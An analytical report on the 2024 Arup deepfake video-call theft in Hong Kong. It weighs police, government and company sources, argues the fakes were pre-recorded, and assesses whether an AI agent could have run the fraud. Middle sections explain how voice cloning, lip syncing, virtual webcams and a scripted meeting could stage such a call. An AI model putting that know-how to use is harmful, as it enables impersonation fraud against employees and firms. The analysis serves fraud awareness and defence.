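# The 2024 Arup deepfake video-call theft as evidence about AI deception capability

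## What happened at Arup's Hong Kong office

In January 2024 fraudsters stole about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) from Arup, a British engineering and design firm, by deceiving an employee in the finance department of its Hong Kong office. They posed as the company's UK-based chief financial officer, drew the employee into a group video call on which every other participant was fake, and had the employee send the money to five bank accounts in Hong Kong. Arup had almost 18,000 staff at the time and annual revenue of about £2.2 billion. Its projects include the Sydney Opera House and the Marina Bay Sands in Singapore. People who write about artificial intelligence often cite the theft as proof of AI's ability to deceive.

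The fakes on the call were deepfakes, which are video, images or sound made or altered by machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A voice clone is a deepfake of a particular person's speech, which software builds from recordings of that person.

The scheme is older than either tool. In executive impersonation fraud, also called CEO fraud, a criminal poses as a company's senior manager to make an employee send money. It is a form of business email compromise, and it needs no AI, since an email in the manager's name can be enough. The money usually goes to a mule account, which is a bank account that someone opens, rents out or sells so that criminals can receive stolen money and pass it on. The five accounts in the Arup case look like mule accounts, but this is an inference, because Hong Kong officials described them only as local bank accounts and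 did not say who held them.

### From the first message to Arup's confirmation

The scammers contacted the employee in mid-January. Harvey Kong wrote in *‘Everyone looked real’*, his South China Morning Post report on the first police briefing, that the employee received a message that appeared to come from the company's UK-based chief financial officer and said a secret transaction had to go ahead. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper with the fullest account of the briefing, reported that the sender then asked the employee to join an "encrypted" meeting with several other people.

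Many retellings say that the employee suspected a phishing attempt (a message that poses as a trusted sender to extract money or information) but dropped the suspicion on seeing familiar faces. This is plausible, but the early reports give it little support. Kong wrote that the employee received "what appeared to be a phishing message", which could reflect the employee's doubt at the time or a description police applied afterwards. Neither The Standard nor the government's later account mentions any doubt.

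On the call the employee saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other staff. The Standard reported that these included likenesses of head office finance staff whom the employee recognised. The supposed chief financial officer spent most of the meeting giving investment instructions and then ended it abruptly. Police later concluded that the fraudsters had recorded the footage beforehand. After the call the fraudsters continued to send payment instructions by instant message.

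The employee made 15 transfers to the five accounts, averaging just over HK$13 million each. About a week later, the employee contacted the UK headquarters, and the fraud came to light. Police received a report on 29 January.

Hong Kong police made the case public at a briefing on Sunday 4 February without naming the company. Baron Chan Shun-ching, an acting senior superintendent in the force's cybercrime bureau, told reporters that earlier victims had been deceived in one-to-one video calls, whereas this employee had joined a group call in which all the other participants were fake. Police said they were publicising the case because it was the first of its kind in Hong Kong and because of the sum involved. They had made no arrest at that point, according to an AFP report published by Hong Kong Free Press.

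The official account had omitted the victim's name for more than three months when Arup identified itself in May, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Arup's spokesman said that the firm had notified police in January, that it could not give details during the investigation, and that the fraud had not affected its financial stability or internal systems. On 26 June 2024 the Secretary for Security, Tang Ping-keung, described the case in a written reply to a member of Hong Kong's Legislative Council. He did not name Arup, but the date, sum and method match those of the Arup case.

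### How much weight each source can bear

Tang's reply, the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, is the best source for the mechanics of the fraud. It is an official text, so its wording doesn't depend on a reporter's notes, and Tang gave it almost five months after the police report, when investigators had had time to correct first impressions. But the case takes up only one paragraph in an answer about deepfake fraud generally, and Tang presented the central technical finding, on how the fraudsters made the video, as what the police "believed" after investigation.

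The next source, the February police briefing, supplies most of the details people remember, including the 15 transfers and the number of faces on the screen. We know of it through several reporters' accounts. Where these agree, they show what police said, but they are not independent evidence of the crime, because the reporters all heard the same officers. The officers in turn relied heavily on the employee; a second, shorter report in The Standard attributed its description of the meeting to the victim's recollection.

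Arup's own statements give little detail about the call but are good evidence of the financial loss. The firm had reasons to say little, since a police investigation was open and it had clients to reassure. It has given assurances that no systems were breached, but it had an interest in saying so. PricewaterhouseCoopers audited the figures in Arup's annual accounts, which are a better source for the cost to the company than anything from the police or the press.

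Later press retellings, security-company blogs and conference talks are the least reliable sources. Most of them repeat the February coverage, and a detail that appears only in these later sources deserves little trust.

This list includes no court record and no published forensic analysis of the video, which would settle disputed points. Neither Tang's reply nor the note in Arup's accounts about the fraud mentions such evidence. Arup commissioned outside experts for what it called a detailed independent investigation, but its accounts give only management's conclusions.

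### Where the accounts differ

Reports differ on how the fraudsters made contact. The South China Morning Post and The Standard wrote of a "message", which is compatible with the Hong Kong Government's later and more specific description of a phishing email. Some of the confusion probably arose because the fraudsters used several channels. Police told reporters that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp.

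The evidence supports only "several" as the number of people on the call. The Standard was the only newspaper to give a figure, four to six besides the employee, and the range suggests recollection rather than a count from a recording. Kong gave no number and reported only that everyone except the victim was a fake representation of a real person. Tang called the event a "group video conference" and mentioned material taken from one impersonated officer, the chief financial officer.

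It is less clear whether the fraudsters reached other real employees. The February reports describe a wider fraud than the popular version, in which one real person joined a call of fakes. Kong opened his article by saying that "employees" at the Hong Kong branch were fooled, and treated the call with the false chief financial officer as one incident among others. According to The Standard, Chan said that the victim's colleagues were also deceived and that the false executive communicated with Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. The Standard's second report added that the fraudsters told other employees to attend the meeting. Tang's reply, however, mentions only one "informant" and one meeting.

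Most of this is consistent with the fraudsters having approached several people in the office, one of whom joined the group call and authorised the payments. If a second genuine employee had been on the call, the police statement that everybody else there was fake would be wrong. None of the reports describes another employee sending money, and none explains what "taken in" meant for the colleagues. They may have believed the messages and passed something on, or only failed to raise an alarm. The fraudsters' contact with several employees deserves more attention than it gets, because an employee whose colleagues have heard from the same executive has some reason to think the request is genuine.

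The Standard reported that the employee made all the transfers within a week, and the South China Morning Post gave the same period in May. But the Post's longer report opens by saying that the company lost the money "in the space of just one month". The dates fit a week better. Counting from the first message in mid-January, about a week of payments and another week before the call to headquarters lead almost exactly to the police report of 29 January. A month of payments would not fit in that period, and the phrase may only mean that the theft took place in January.

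Arup's chair, Jerome Frost, wrote in *Creating Sustainable Futures*, the firm's annual report for 2023/24, that criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images" to carry out the fraud. His foreword to Arup's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) repeats the sentence, so the two documents count as one statement. The voice and images match the video call, but the police accounts don't mention signatures. If Frost was right about them, the employee probably also saw forged documents, perhaps a payment authorisation or a confidentiality agreement. Frost did not say what the criminals signed or how they made the signatures. He became chair in April 2024, after the theft, and was presumably summarising what the firm had learned from its inquiries.

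People retelling the Arup case can also mix in details from a similar one. The Hong Kong Government described a second fraud, on 20 May 2024, in which somebody posed as the UK chief financial officer of a multinational trading company. It began with a WhatsApp message, involved a video conference of nearly 30 minutes and cost the company nearly HK$4 million. Tang gave no duration for the Arup call.

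### What it cost, and where the case stands

British accounts of the theft usually put the loss at roughly £20 million, which is what HK$200 million was worth in January 2024. Arup gave a higher figure in December 2024, when it announced that the fraud "along with its associated costs" had come to £25.4 million. Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the year ended 31 March 2025 includes the same amount in its comparative figures for exceptional items (note 10), which are costs or gains that a company shows separately because their size or rarity would otherwise distort the picture of the year's trading.

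The £25 million entry is labelled "Fraud incident and associated costs", so it includes more than the sum stolen. This explains why it is about £5 million higher than the other figure. The outside investigation and the accompanying review of the firm's financial controls and records are obvious candidates for part of the difference, but Arup published no breakdown.

Arup had revenue of £2.2 billion, so its claim that the fraud did not affect its financial stability is fair, but the loss was still serious. The £25.4 million loss was equal to almost a quarter of the firm's operating profit before exceptional items, which was £107.7 million in the year to March 2024. It was also slightly more than the £24.4 million that remained as profit after tax.

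The trade magazine Building reported that the fraud had cost Arup £25 million in its 2024 accounts, that the matter "had now been resolved", and that the firm had booked no exceptional item for it in 2025. The note in Arup's accounts confirms both figures, listing £25.4 million for 2024 and nothing for 2025, but gives much less support to "resolved". It describes only the firm's own review as complete. After that review, management were satisfied that the fraud was an isolated incident. They believed that a third party had carried out a "social engineering led attack", meaning one that works by manipulating people rather than breaking into computers, and that it had not compromised the company's systems or leaked any personal or project information. The note doesn't mention an arrest, a conviction or the return of any money, so it doesn't support reading "resolved" to mean that the thieves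 were caught.

The accounts also suggest that Arup did not recover a large part of the £20 million during the year to March 2025. A recovery of that size would probably appear as a credit among the exceptional items, next to the original charge, but no such credit is listed. The cash-flow statement shows a net outflow of £19.8 million on exceptional items that year, which equals the cost of redundancies and shows no sign of money coming back. Other income lists research credits, service income and government grants, but no insurance payment or recovered funds.

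This is reasonable evidence against a large recovery in that year, but it does not rule out recovery. If banks had frozen and returned some of the money before 31 March 2024, the £25.4 million could already be a net figure. Arup could also have recorded a smaller repayment under a general line of the accounts. The accounts do not cover trading after March 2025.

Frost wrote that the attack had prompted a thorough review of the firm's governance and processes. Arup later reported that its audit committee had received briefings during 2024/25 on strengthening fraud risk management, and that its board had approved a Fraud Prevention Policy in July 2025. It did not link the policy to the theft. A separate overhaul gave Arup a new board and its first chief executive in April 2025. It followed an agreement in September 2023, four months before the theft, between the board and the trustees who own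 the firm to review how they governed it.

The last firm official statement on the status of the criminal case is Tang's reply of June 2024, in which he told legislators that the police were still investigating. The nine arrests mentioned in the same reply were for a different case. Police made them in August 2023, before the Arup theft, and the suspects belonged to a local syndicate accused of using a face-swapping program to apply for loans. That case involved HK$200,000, a thousandth of what Arup lost. On 22 October 2025 the directors signed the accounts containing the note on the fraud, but the note does not state whether the police investigation had ended. These documents do not identify the thieves, and they are not enough to show that the case has been solved or that it is still open in 2026.

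## What the AI software produced: recorded footage or live imitation

The fraudsters probably finished the fake footage before the Arup employee joined the call, in which case none of the figures on screen could have answered a question. Hong Kong police gave this account at their February 2024 briefing, and the Secretary for Security, Tang Ping-keung, repeated it in June, but many later writers have described the fakes as live or interactive. Recorded footage and live imitation differ in what the software has to do and how much human work they require.

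### Recorded and live deepfakes

A pre-recorded deepfake is fake footage made before a call and played during it. The picture and sound stay the same whatever the viewer says or does. Making one takes source material, a script and some time, but the software doesn't need to understand the victim, because it has finished running before the victim joins.

A live deepfake is a fake face or voice that software generates during the call, which allows it to respond to the victim. Typically, a person talks and moves in front of a camera while the software substitutes the impersonated person's face and voice. The performer still has to understand the victim's questions and think of plausible answers. In *Project Havoc*, a demonstration by the security company JUMPSEC, the software ran on a gaming laptop and needed about ten minutes of audio and a handful of still images, but the testers still had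 to coach themselves in the executive's intonation and accent. A conversational AI system could in principle replace the performer, and software would then be choosing the words as well as generating the face and voice.

An operator could also prepare recorded clips and choose when to play each one, a method between recorded footage and live imitation. Trend Micro, a security company, thought in February 2024 that the Arup fraudsters had probably done this. An operator listening to the call could pause a clip or pick the next one, and a victim might take that for a response.

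Live fakes were already possible in January 2024, so technical limits alone don't show whether the fraudsters used recorded footage or a live imitation. *DF-Captcha* (2022), a proposal for exposing fake callers, acknowledged that most methods could not run in real time but cited research that used a person's movements to animate a still photograph live. *Discussion Paper* (Frankovits and Mirsky, 2023) treated real-time impersonation as something attackers could already do. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) listed frauds that it attributed to live fakes, including a 2019 phone call that cost a company $243,000.

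Hong Kong police knew of the technique too. In 2023 Baron Chan, who later led the briefing on the Arup case, told the South China Morning Post that the force had not yet seen scams using deepfakes. The newspaper's editorial *Deepfake warning is a timely wake-up call* reported a police warning that cheap tools could swap faces even in real time. The police therefore knew of both methods when they described the Arup footage as pre-recorded, the less remarkable of the two.

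In the Chinese version of its commentary, Trend Micro also concluded that a live call was unlikely, but its argument was weaker. It reasoned that most tools at the time needed about 30 seconds to produce a clip of a few sentences. This is a good reason to doubt that software was turning typed replies into video during the meeting, but it doesn't apply to a face swap with a human performer, which doesn't involve generating video from text.

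A better reason for the fraudsters to record was quality. Someone preparing a video can discard a bad take, correct a flickering jaw and match the sound to the lips, whereas a live system shows the victim whatever it produces. According to a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post about faked video testimony, live fakes lagged behind recorded ones because they lacked post-processing and fine-tuning. Faking a call live also gets harder as more people appear on the screen, because each one who speaks and reacts needs a separate performance.

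### What the police concluded, and on what grounds

Chan said at the briefing that he believed the fraudsters had obtained videos beforehand and added AI-generated voices to them, according to RTHK (2024), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. RTHK also reported that the fraudsters had based the figures in the video call on genuine past online conferences. Chan told reporters that the source material came from YouTube, according to the AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press. The South China Morning Post editorial *Beware sophisticated deepfake scams* added that the fraudsters had used AI to imitate their targets' voices "reading from a script".

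Reports of the meeting are consistent with recorded footage. The fraudsters had the employee briefly introduce himself or herself, and The Standard reported that the employee had no other chance to interact. Tang told legislators in his written reply for the Hong Kong Government that the fraudster ended the meeting "under some pretext", and that there had been no interaction between fraudster and victim because the meeting was pre-recorded.

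There are two claims here, and the evidence for them is unequal. One is that nobody on the call conversed with the employee, which the employee would know first-hand. Someone who has just sent away HK$200 million also has a strong reason to describe the fakes as responsive and hard to see through, so an account in which the fakes barely acknowledged the victim is more credible.

The lack of conversation does not prove that the footage was pre-recorded. A performer with a live face swap could have read out a script, ignored the employee and hung up, and the employee would have seen the same thing. Tang inferred the lack of interaction from the use of a recording, so the police presumably had a separate reason to believe the footage was recorded, but he didn't give one. They may have found the original clips online and matched them to the employee's description, or they may have had a saved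 copy of the meeting or connection records from the video service provider. The police have not published any such material or said whether a copy of the call exists. The University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis* reported that, as of late 2025, nobody had publicly released new information about the attacker.

Police in Singapore have shown what fuller disclosure looks like. In May 2026 the Singapore Police Force, in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), described a fabricated meeting about the situation in the Strait of Hormuz. The fake participants included Singapore's president and prime minister, and the fraudsters introduced the victim as one of several guests from the private sector. The police had obtained footage of the call, and they explained what they saw in it:

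- The speech did not match the speakers' lips, which suggested that the fraudsters had laid false audio over recorded video.
- One account carried all the speech throughout the call, although in a real meeting each participant's voice comes from that participant's own account.
- The background was distorted, and a partly hidden Zoom logo did not line up with the foreground, which the police took as a sign of manipulation with AI.

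Observations like these let an outsider follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, but for the Arup call the public has only the police's conclusion that the footage was prerecorded. That is still the best account available, because the police held to it from February to June and it explains the one-sided meeting more simply than a live imitation does. No published evidence contradicts it.

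### How such footage could be made in January 2024

Chan's description implies that the fraudsters began with the voice. A voice-cloning program is trained on recordings of many people to learn how voices differ. From a sample of one speaker, it computes a numerical description of that person's voice, which a speech generator uses to read any text in a similar voice. Other programs make one person's speech sound like another's, while largely keeping the original timing and emphasis. *DF-Captcha* cited research in which five seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice, and a senior executive who speaks at public events leaves far more than that online. When a writer for the accountancy body ICAEW tried to fake himself in October 2024, turning text into cloned speech was practically immediate, so the voice was probably not the most time-consuming part for the fraudsters.

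The cloned speech then has to be matched to video. Hong Kong Polytechnic University distinguishes lip syncing, which matches a person's lip movements to false audio, from face re-enactment, which copies one person's expressions or lip movements onto another's face. In lip syncing, the software redraws the area around the mouth frame by frame and can leave the rest of the original video alone, including the eyes, hands and room. Re-enactment can start from a single photograph. In face swapping, an actor performs the scene instead, and the software puts the target's face over the actor's. Commercial avatar services handled much of this work for their users. According to Trend Micro, a service such as HeyGen could learn from real footage of a speaker and within minutes produce a video of that speaker delivering a script.

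Reports differ on which of these methods the fraudsters used. Chan described downloaded videos with added voices, which sounds like lip syncing, or even genuine footage with only the soundtrack changed. Yang (2024), in *Deepfake video scams prompt police warning*, wrote that the fraudsters had superimposed real people's faces on fraudulent footage, which is face swapping. But Yang did not attribute that statement to the police, and it may be only a general explanation of the word "deepfake". When he reported the investigators' findings, he described online videos of the executives synchronised with pre-recorded voices, which agrees with Chan's account.

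If Chan was right, much of what the employee saw may have been real footage of colleagues in online meetings, with fake speech added. An old clip of someone listening to a webinar can pass, unaltered, for a clip of them listening to the chief financial officer. Arup's statement that "fake voices and images were used", quoted by Tech Monitor, doesn't exclude this possibility, because genuine footage is also fake when presented as a meeting that never took place. *Deepfake*, from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), describes a similar method in a video from the same month, January 2024. Fraudsters generated a fake voice for the city's chief executive, John Lee, to make an investment advertisement look authentic.

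The AI software could have produced as little as one voice or as much as a full set of faces and voices. The police account supports an amount closer to the low end, at least for the images.

The colleagues' likenesses also remain partly unexplained. Head office finance staff, whose likenesses the employee recognised, appear on YouTube much less often than a chief financial officer does. Tang accounted only for the clips and voice of the impersonated officer. Kong wrote of "publicly available video and other footage" without saying what the other footage was, and RTHK's "online conferences" could mean public webinars or internal meetings. Recordings of internal meetings would be hard to reconcile with Arup's assurance that nobody had compromised its systems, unless an employee had shared them or posted them publicly. The fraudsters may not have needed video for the minor parts, since re-enactment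 software could already make the person in a staff photograph blink and turn their head.

A finished video is easy to play in a meeting. Video-calling programs show whatever the selected camera supplies, and ordinary broadcasting software can register as a camera and supply a recorded file. JUMPSEC's testers used this kind of virtual webcam to send their live fake. To show several people, fraudsters can log in under several names and play a clip through each, or play one prepared video of an entire meeting. Hong Kong police did not say which method the Arup fraudsters used, how many accounts were on the call or which company's service carried it.

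### How the staging hid the lack of interaction

People on an ordinary work call greet each other by name, ask whether the sound is working and interrupt, and a recording could not respond to them. The Arup fraudsters needed a meeting in which the employee would not expect such exchanges. They presented it as confidential and put a senior executive in charge. According to The Standard, they also claimed to be busy, which made the employee reluctant to interrupt. In The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*, Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the cybercrime bureau, said that subordinates generally don't interrupt their superiors, and that scammers who say they are busy and leave straight after giving instructions allow no time for clarification.

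The other faces on the call helped make the deception believable. A superior who never reacts soon seems odd in a call between two people, but in a briefing with four to six others, most people say nothing most of the time, and an employee can sit through it without being spoken to. Reporters attributed the instructions mainly to the supposed chief financial officer, so the fake colleagues may have needed to do little more than appear. They may also have spoken, since RTHK reported that they sounded like the employee's colleagues as well as looking like them.

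The meeting seems to have called for a response from the employee only once, during the self-introduction. Fraudsters can handle this with a recording by leaving a gap after the request for introductions and following it with a remark that would suit any answer. An operator could also have paused the video until the employee finished. Having a turn to speak probably made the meeting feel more like a conversation than it was. In the Singapore case, the fraudsters went further and tailored a recording to the victim by having the fake prime minister acknowledge the victim's attendance in the closing remarks. The Hong Kong accounts don't say whether the fake chief financial officer addressed the employee by name.

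This staging could have failed if the employee had asked a question, because a recording would have responded with silence or an irrelevant sentence. RTHK reported that police advised people to ask questions in video meetings to verify who the other participants were, which is the right defence against a recording. Some of the other advice makes more sense against a live fake. Tyler Chan suggested asking others in a meeting to cover part of their faces. Fang Yu, a researcher at the China Computer Federation, told Yang that people should ask a caller to wave a hand in front of the face, because the movement disrupts real-time face-swapping software. A recorded figure would also fail these tests, but only because it cannot respond to any request. Police were advising the public about future frauds as well as this one, so the advice is not evidence that the Arup fakes were live, though a reader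 could easily have taken it that way.

### The one-to-one video calls

The February reports also describe one-to-one video calls between the false executive and Hong Kong staff, which are harder to explain as recordings. Global News' *Company out $35M after scammers stage video call with deepfake CFO, coworkers* put such calls in the week after the group meeting, while the employee was making the transfers. No report describes what anyone saw on these calls, how long they lasted or whether the caller answered questions. Tang's reply in June doesn't mention them.

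If the caller did answer questions, somebody was performing live, perhaps behind a swapped face and a cloned voice. The fraudsters could instead have played another short clip and blamed a bad connection, or kept the camera off and typed. AFP's wording slightly favours a recording. It reported Chan as saying that the deepfake "videos", in the plural, were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim. This could cover every video the fraudsters used on the employee, or only the several figures in the group meeting, and it doesn't cover calls to other staff. The finding of no interaction is therefore well supported for the group meeting but uncertain for everything else.

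The Hong Kong fraud of May 2024 shows that fraudsters could use recorded material without other fake colleagues on the call. In that case, someone posing as a chief financial officer took nearly HK$4 million from another company. Clifford Lo of the South China Morning Post reported that the fraudster messaged an employee to ask for a Zoom call the next day, then ordered the payment during the call. According to Tang, police believed the suspect had altered public online videos with deepfake technology and then "played the altered content" in the meeting.

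That call lasted nearly 30 minutes, which is a long time for a recording to hold someone's attention without responding to her. The fake officer may have delivered a long briefing, or an operator may have switched between clips. Tang said there was no interaction in the Arup call but did not say so about this one, so the victim may have had some exchange with the fraudster. He again presented the finding about technique as a belief. Still, the police attributed the same basic method to two frauds four months apart, and the later one had no obvious group of onlookers. This makes it more plausible, but does not establish, that the one-to-one calls to Arup staff were also recordings.

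Fraudsters also kept using recorded footage after live tools had improved. In the Singapore case of May 2026, the police again found recorded video with false speech added. After the meeting, a scammer posing as a lawyer contacted the victim separately and did the persuading about money, much as the Arup fraudsters followed up with instant messages. A recording takes few resources and is predictable, so criminals who can arrange a meeting in which nobody expects to talk have little reason to attempt anything harder.

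### How the call became "real-time" in later accounts

The police finding was public from the first day, and accurate accounts of it continued to appear. In August 2024, *Deep sham* (Chen and Hu, 2024) named Arup and reported that the meeting was pre-recorded and that the employee had no actual interaction with the fraudsters. Later writers on the case could have found both the company's name and the finding in that one English-language article.

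The story had started to change much earlier. NDTV's *Biggest Deepfake Fraud?*, an early report, said the scammers used "a scripted self-introduction", apparently a garbled version of the introduction that the victim gave. This turned evidence of how little the employee was able to say into part of the fakes' performance. In March 2024 Yang wrote that the employee "interacted with" the supposed executives, although he also reported that the fakes avoided extended conversation and only gave orders. By May, *Arup's $25M Deepfake Loss* (2024), published by Adaptive Security, which sells training against such attacks, was using the case to announce an era of "multi-person, real-time video deepfakes".

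Later versions are more definite:

| Account | How it describes the call |
|---|---|
| Ghosemajumder (2025), in the business magazine Inc. | "interactive, realistic deepfake simulations" of the executives |
| ETC Journal (2025) | a "real-time deepfake meeting", which it attributes to police suspicions |
| EA Crux Project, a wiki on AI risk | "Real-time generation during Microsoft Teams call" |
| PYMNTS's *AI Fraud Now Fakes the Whole Meeting* (2026) | a fabricated environment run "in real time across a live meeting platform" |
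| Lupa.cz, a Czech technology site (October 2026) | the fake colleagues reacted to the employee's questions |

None of these passages cites a recording of the call, a forensic report or a named investigator as evidence that the fakes were live. ETC Journal comes closest by attributing its account to the police, but that account contradicts what Chan told reporters and what Tang told legislators. The EA Crux Project named a video service that none of the police accounts mention. Lupa.cz gave no source for its claim about questions and answers, which is the most specific in the group and contradicts the police version most directly.

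Some of this may be loose wording. A video call takes place live even when one side is playing a recording, so a writer can call the meeting live without meaning that the faces were. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) described the case as perhaps the first known use of several deepfakes "in a live business meeting", which is true if "live" refers only to the meeting but misleading if readers apply it to the deepfakes. (It also called the Arup employee a bank manager, probably by confusion with an older US$35 million voice fraud that it described alongside this one.) PYMNTS's phrase has the same ambiguity. Trend Micro's original commentary said that the fraudsters had probably made clips in advance "to play in real-time during the call". A writer who repeated this without mentioning that the clips were made in advance would be reporting a live deepfake.

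The other accounts are harder to excuse, because Ghosemajumder's word "interactive" and Lupa.cz's description of questions being answered both rule out a recording. The writers may have assumed that a fake convincing enough to obtain US$25 million must have been able to talk, a natural assumption for anyone who hasn't read how the fraudsters ran the meeting. *Turing AV editions*, a page from Lancaster University, avoids the mistake. It calls the Arup case a landmark but suggests that fully interactive audiovisual attacks at scale might still be some time away.

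Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, tried to make a live deepfake video of himself after the theft, and retellings have also changed the details of his attempt. He told the World Economic Forum, in the interview *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’*, that he did it out of curiosity, using open-source software, and that it took him about 45 minutes. He said the result "wasn't particularly convincing", though he was surprised by how much he could achieve in that time.

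Greig's experiment is weak evidence about what the thieves could do. He was one person copying his own face, he works in technology, and he described neither the software nor any test on a viewer. It does suggest that a competent person with free tools could make a crude live fake, and that an afternoon's work would not have fooled a colleague. Thieves with weeks to prepare could have done better, but they would have gained more by working on a recording, where they could keep every improvement. *Arup Deepfake*, by PurpleSec, another security company, says that "realistic" deepfakes take approximately 45 minutes with free software. If that figure comes from Greig, PurpleSec left out his verdict on the result.

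## What people had to do: research, script, direction and laundering

The fake meeting was one step in a fraud that lasted about two weeks. Before the meeting, the fraudsters had to choose a company, an employee and a story. Afterwards, they had to direct 15 payments and get the money out of five bank accounts before anyone froze it. Hong Kong police have not publicly identified any of the fraudsters, so we can only infer that people rather than software did this work. The inference is strong, though stronger for some tasks than for others.

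### The tasks behind the theft

In the table, "inferred" means that there is good reason to think a person did the task, though nobody has identified that person. "Unknown" means that the evidence fits a person and software about equally well, or that there is no evidence.

| Task | What police, officials or Arup have reported | Did a person do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the firm | Nothing | Unknown |
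| Finding an employee able to move money | The fraudsters approached several people in the Hong Kong office, according to The Standard; the one who paid worked in finance | Inferred |
| Learning who the chief financial officer and finance colleagues were | The employee recognised the fake colleagues; nobody has explained how the fraudsters knew whom to copy | Unknown |
| Collecting footage | Police believed the fraudsters had downloaded public video of the chief financial officer, according to the Hong Kong Government | Inferred |
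| Writing the pretext and script | The pretext was a confidential transaction; no text of the script is public | Inferred for the plan, unknown for the wording |
| Making contact | The fraudsters sent an email in the chief financial officer's name, and also used WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls | Inferred |
| Running the call | The employee gave a short self-introduction, received instructions and saw the meeting end abruptly | Inferred |
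| Steering the payments | Instructions continued by instant message; The Standard reported 15 transfers within a week | Documented for the employee who paid, inferred for whoever sent the messages |
| Forging signatures | Arup reported fake signatures but did not describe them | Unknown |
| Supplying five Hong Kong accounts | The accounts were local; nobody has named the holders | Inferred |
| Moving the money on | Nothing, though Arup's later accounts show no sign of a large recovery | Inferred |

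The employee is the only person whose part in the theft is on record. That part was essential because the fraudsters apparently never broke into Arup's bank accounts or payment system, and relied on the employee's authority to approve the transfers. They therefore needed no hacking skill, but they did have to keep the employee cooperating for a week.

The fraudsters may have easily found out who worked in Arup's finance team, since large companies publish the names of their senior executives and many employees list their job titles on networking sites. Outsiders have more difficulty learning which employee can release HK$200 million. The fraudsters contacted several people in the office, so they may have found the right one by seeing who answered.

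It is unknown whether the thieves had inside knowledge. They copied colleagues whom the employee recognised. Help from someone at the firm would have made this easier, but public profiles could have been enough. Neither Arup's conclusion that a third party carried out the attack nor its assurance about its networks rules out inside knowledge, since an outsider could have bought information from an employee or coaxed it out of one.

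The 15 transfers averaged HK$13 million, which could reflect a limit on what the employee could approve at one time. Fraudsters who knew that limit would probably have had inside help. But the bank may have set the limit, or the fraudsters may have split the money to attract less attention, or kept asking for more because each request worked. Nobody has published the dates or amounts of the individual transfers, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

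Sending the payment instructions was the task most likely to involve real conversation. The employee needed account details and amounts. They would probably also have had questions or delays to report during a week of very large transfers, and a recording could not have responded to those. Police have not published the messages, so it is unclear how much the employee wrote back or how quickly the supposed chief financial officer answered.

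### Could an AI agent have run the fraud in January 2024?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and takes actions, such as searching the web, running code and sending messages, with little human direction. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, was among the strongest language models available when the fraudsters contacted Arup. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, put GPT-4's "50% time horizon" at 3.5 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

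For such a figure, METR first estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-4 had about an even chance on a task that would take a skilled person three and a half minutes, and worse odds on longer ones. The figure describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model could keep running.

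The Arup fraud took far longer than 3.5 minutes. Even without the preparation, the fraudsters had to keep a consistent story going for about two weeks across email, instant messages and video. Weak agents fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. An agent that has a 50% chance of completing each of ten steps, and cannot recover from a mistake, will finish about one attempt in a thousand (0.5 to the power of ten is 1 in 1,024). This is an illustration rather than an estimate of GPT-4's chances against Arup, because real agents can sometimes notice an error and try again, and the steps of a fraud are not equally hard.

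METR's tasks don't involve impersonating an executive, calming a nervous employee or obtaining a bank account, so its figure doesn't measure skill at fraud. GPT-4 may have been better at writing a persuasive message than its result on software tasks would suggest, because an imperfect message can still work, while one wrong line may make a program fail completely. The figure also describes a model working alone, and a model can accomplish much more when a person corrects its mistakes.

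A more serious objection to relying on the figure is that a fraudster doesn't need to succeed half the time. An agent that failed with 999 companies and succeeded with the thousandth could still have stolen HK$200 million, and only the success would have made the news. But so many attempts should have left traces, such as fake executives who contradicted themselves or meetings that went wrong. The Hong Kong Government reported that police, who began keeping separate figures on deepfake fraud in 2023, had received only three cases by the end of May 2024, including the Arup theft. This is only moderate evidence against many failed attempts, since a company that sees through a fake has little reason to call the police, and the failures could have happened in other countries. Repeated attempts also help only with tasks an agent can sometimes do, so they would not have helped an agent that had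 no way of obtaining bank accounts.

A chatbot could plausibly have helped with the wording, but nobody has published the messages, so there is no evidence either way. Drafting a polite email from a British finance director about a confidential deal takes a person a few minutes, which is about the length of task GPT-4 could manage, and the fraudsters could have discarded any draft that sounded wrong. A chatbot's safeguards would probably not have blocked a request for such an email, because it looks like ordinary office work. If the fraudsters used a chatbot, somebody still had to decide whom to write to, what to ask for and what to do when the employee answered.

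### The people behind similar frauds

Police and prosecutors have exposed several groups that used deepfakes to steal money, and these cases give some idea of how many people such work takes and what they do. One group was active in Hong Kong at the time of the Arup theft, though nothing published connects the two. In October 2024 police raided its premises in an industrial building in Hung Hom, Kowloon, and arrested 27 people over a romance fraud. They put the losses at more than HK$360 million, according to RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024). The syndicate had set up its 4,000-square-foot centre in October 2023 and then started to recruit workers, police said in The Star's *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* (2024).

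The fraud began with a text message that appeared to come from an attractive woman who claimed to have added the wrong number. Workers then built an online romance and persuaded the victim to put money into cryptocurrency on a fake trading platform. Fang Chi-kin, who headed the regional crime unit, said the workers first sent AI-generated photographs, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. If a victim asked for a video call, they used live deepfakes to change their own faces and voices.

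The software supplied the woman's appearance, and people in the syndicate did nearly everything else. The syndicate had departments for different stages of the fraud and a manual on exploiting victims' emotions, according to International Business Times UK's *Hong Kong Tech And Digitial Media Graduates Arrested*. Six of those arrested were university graduates whom the syndicate had allegedly hired to build the trading platforms. The Standard's *Police arrest 27 for deepfake love scams totaling 360m* reported that the scammers were mostly men posing as women, that the syndicate trained them, and that members with triad backgrounds ran the operation.

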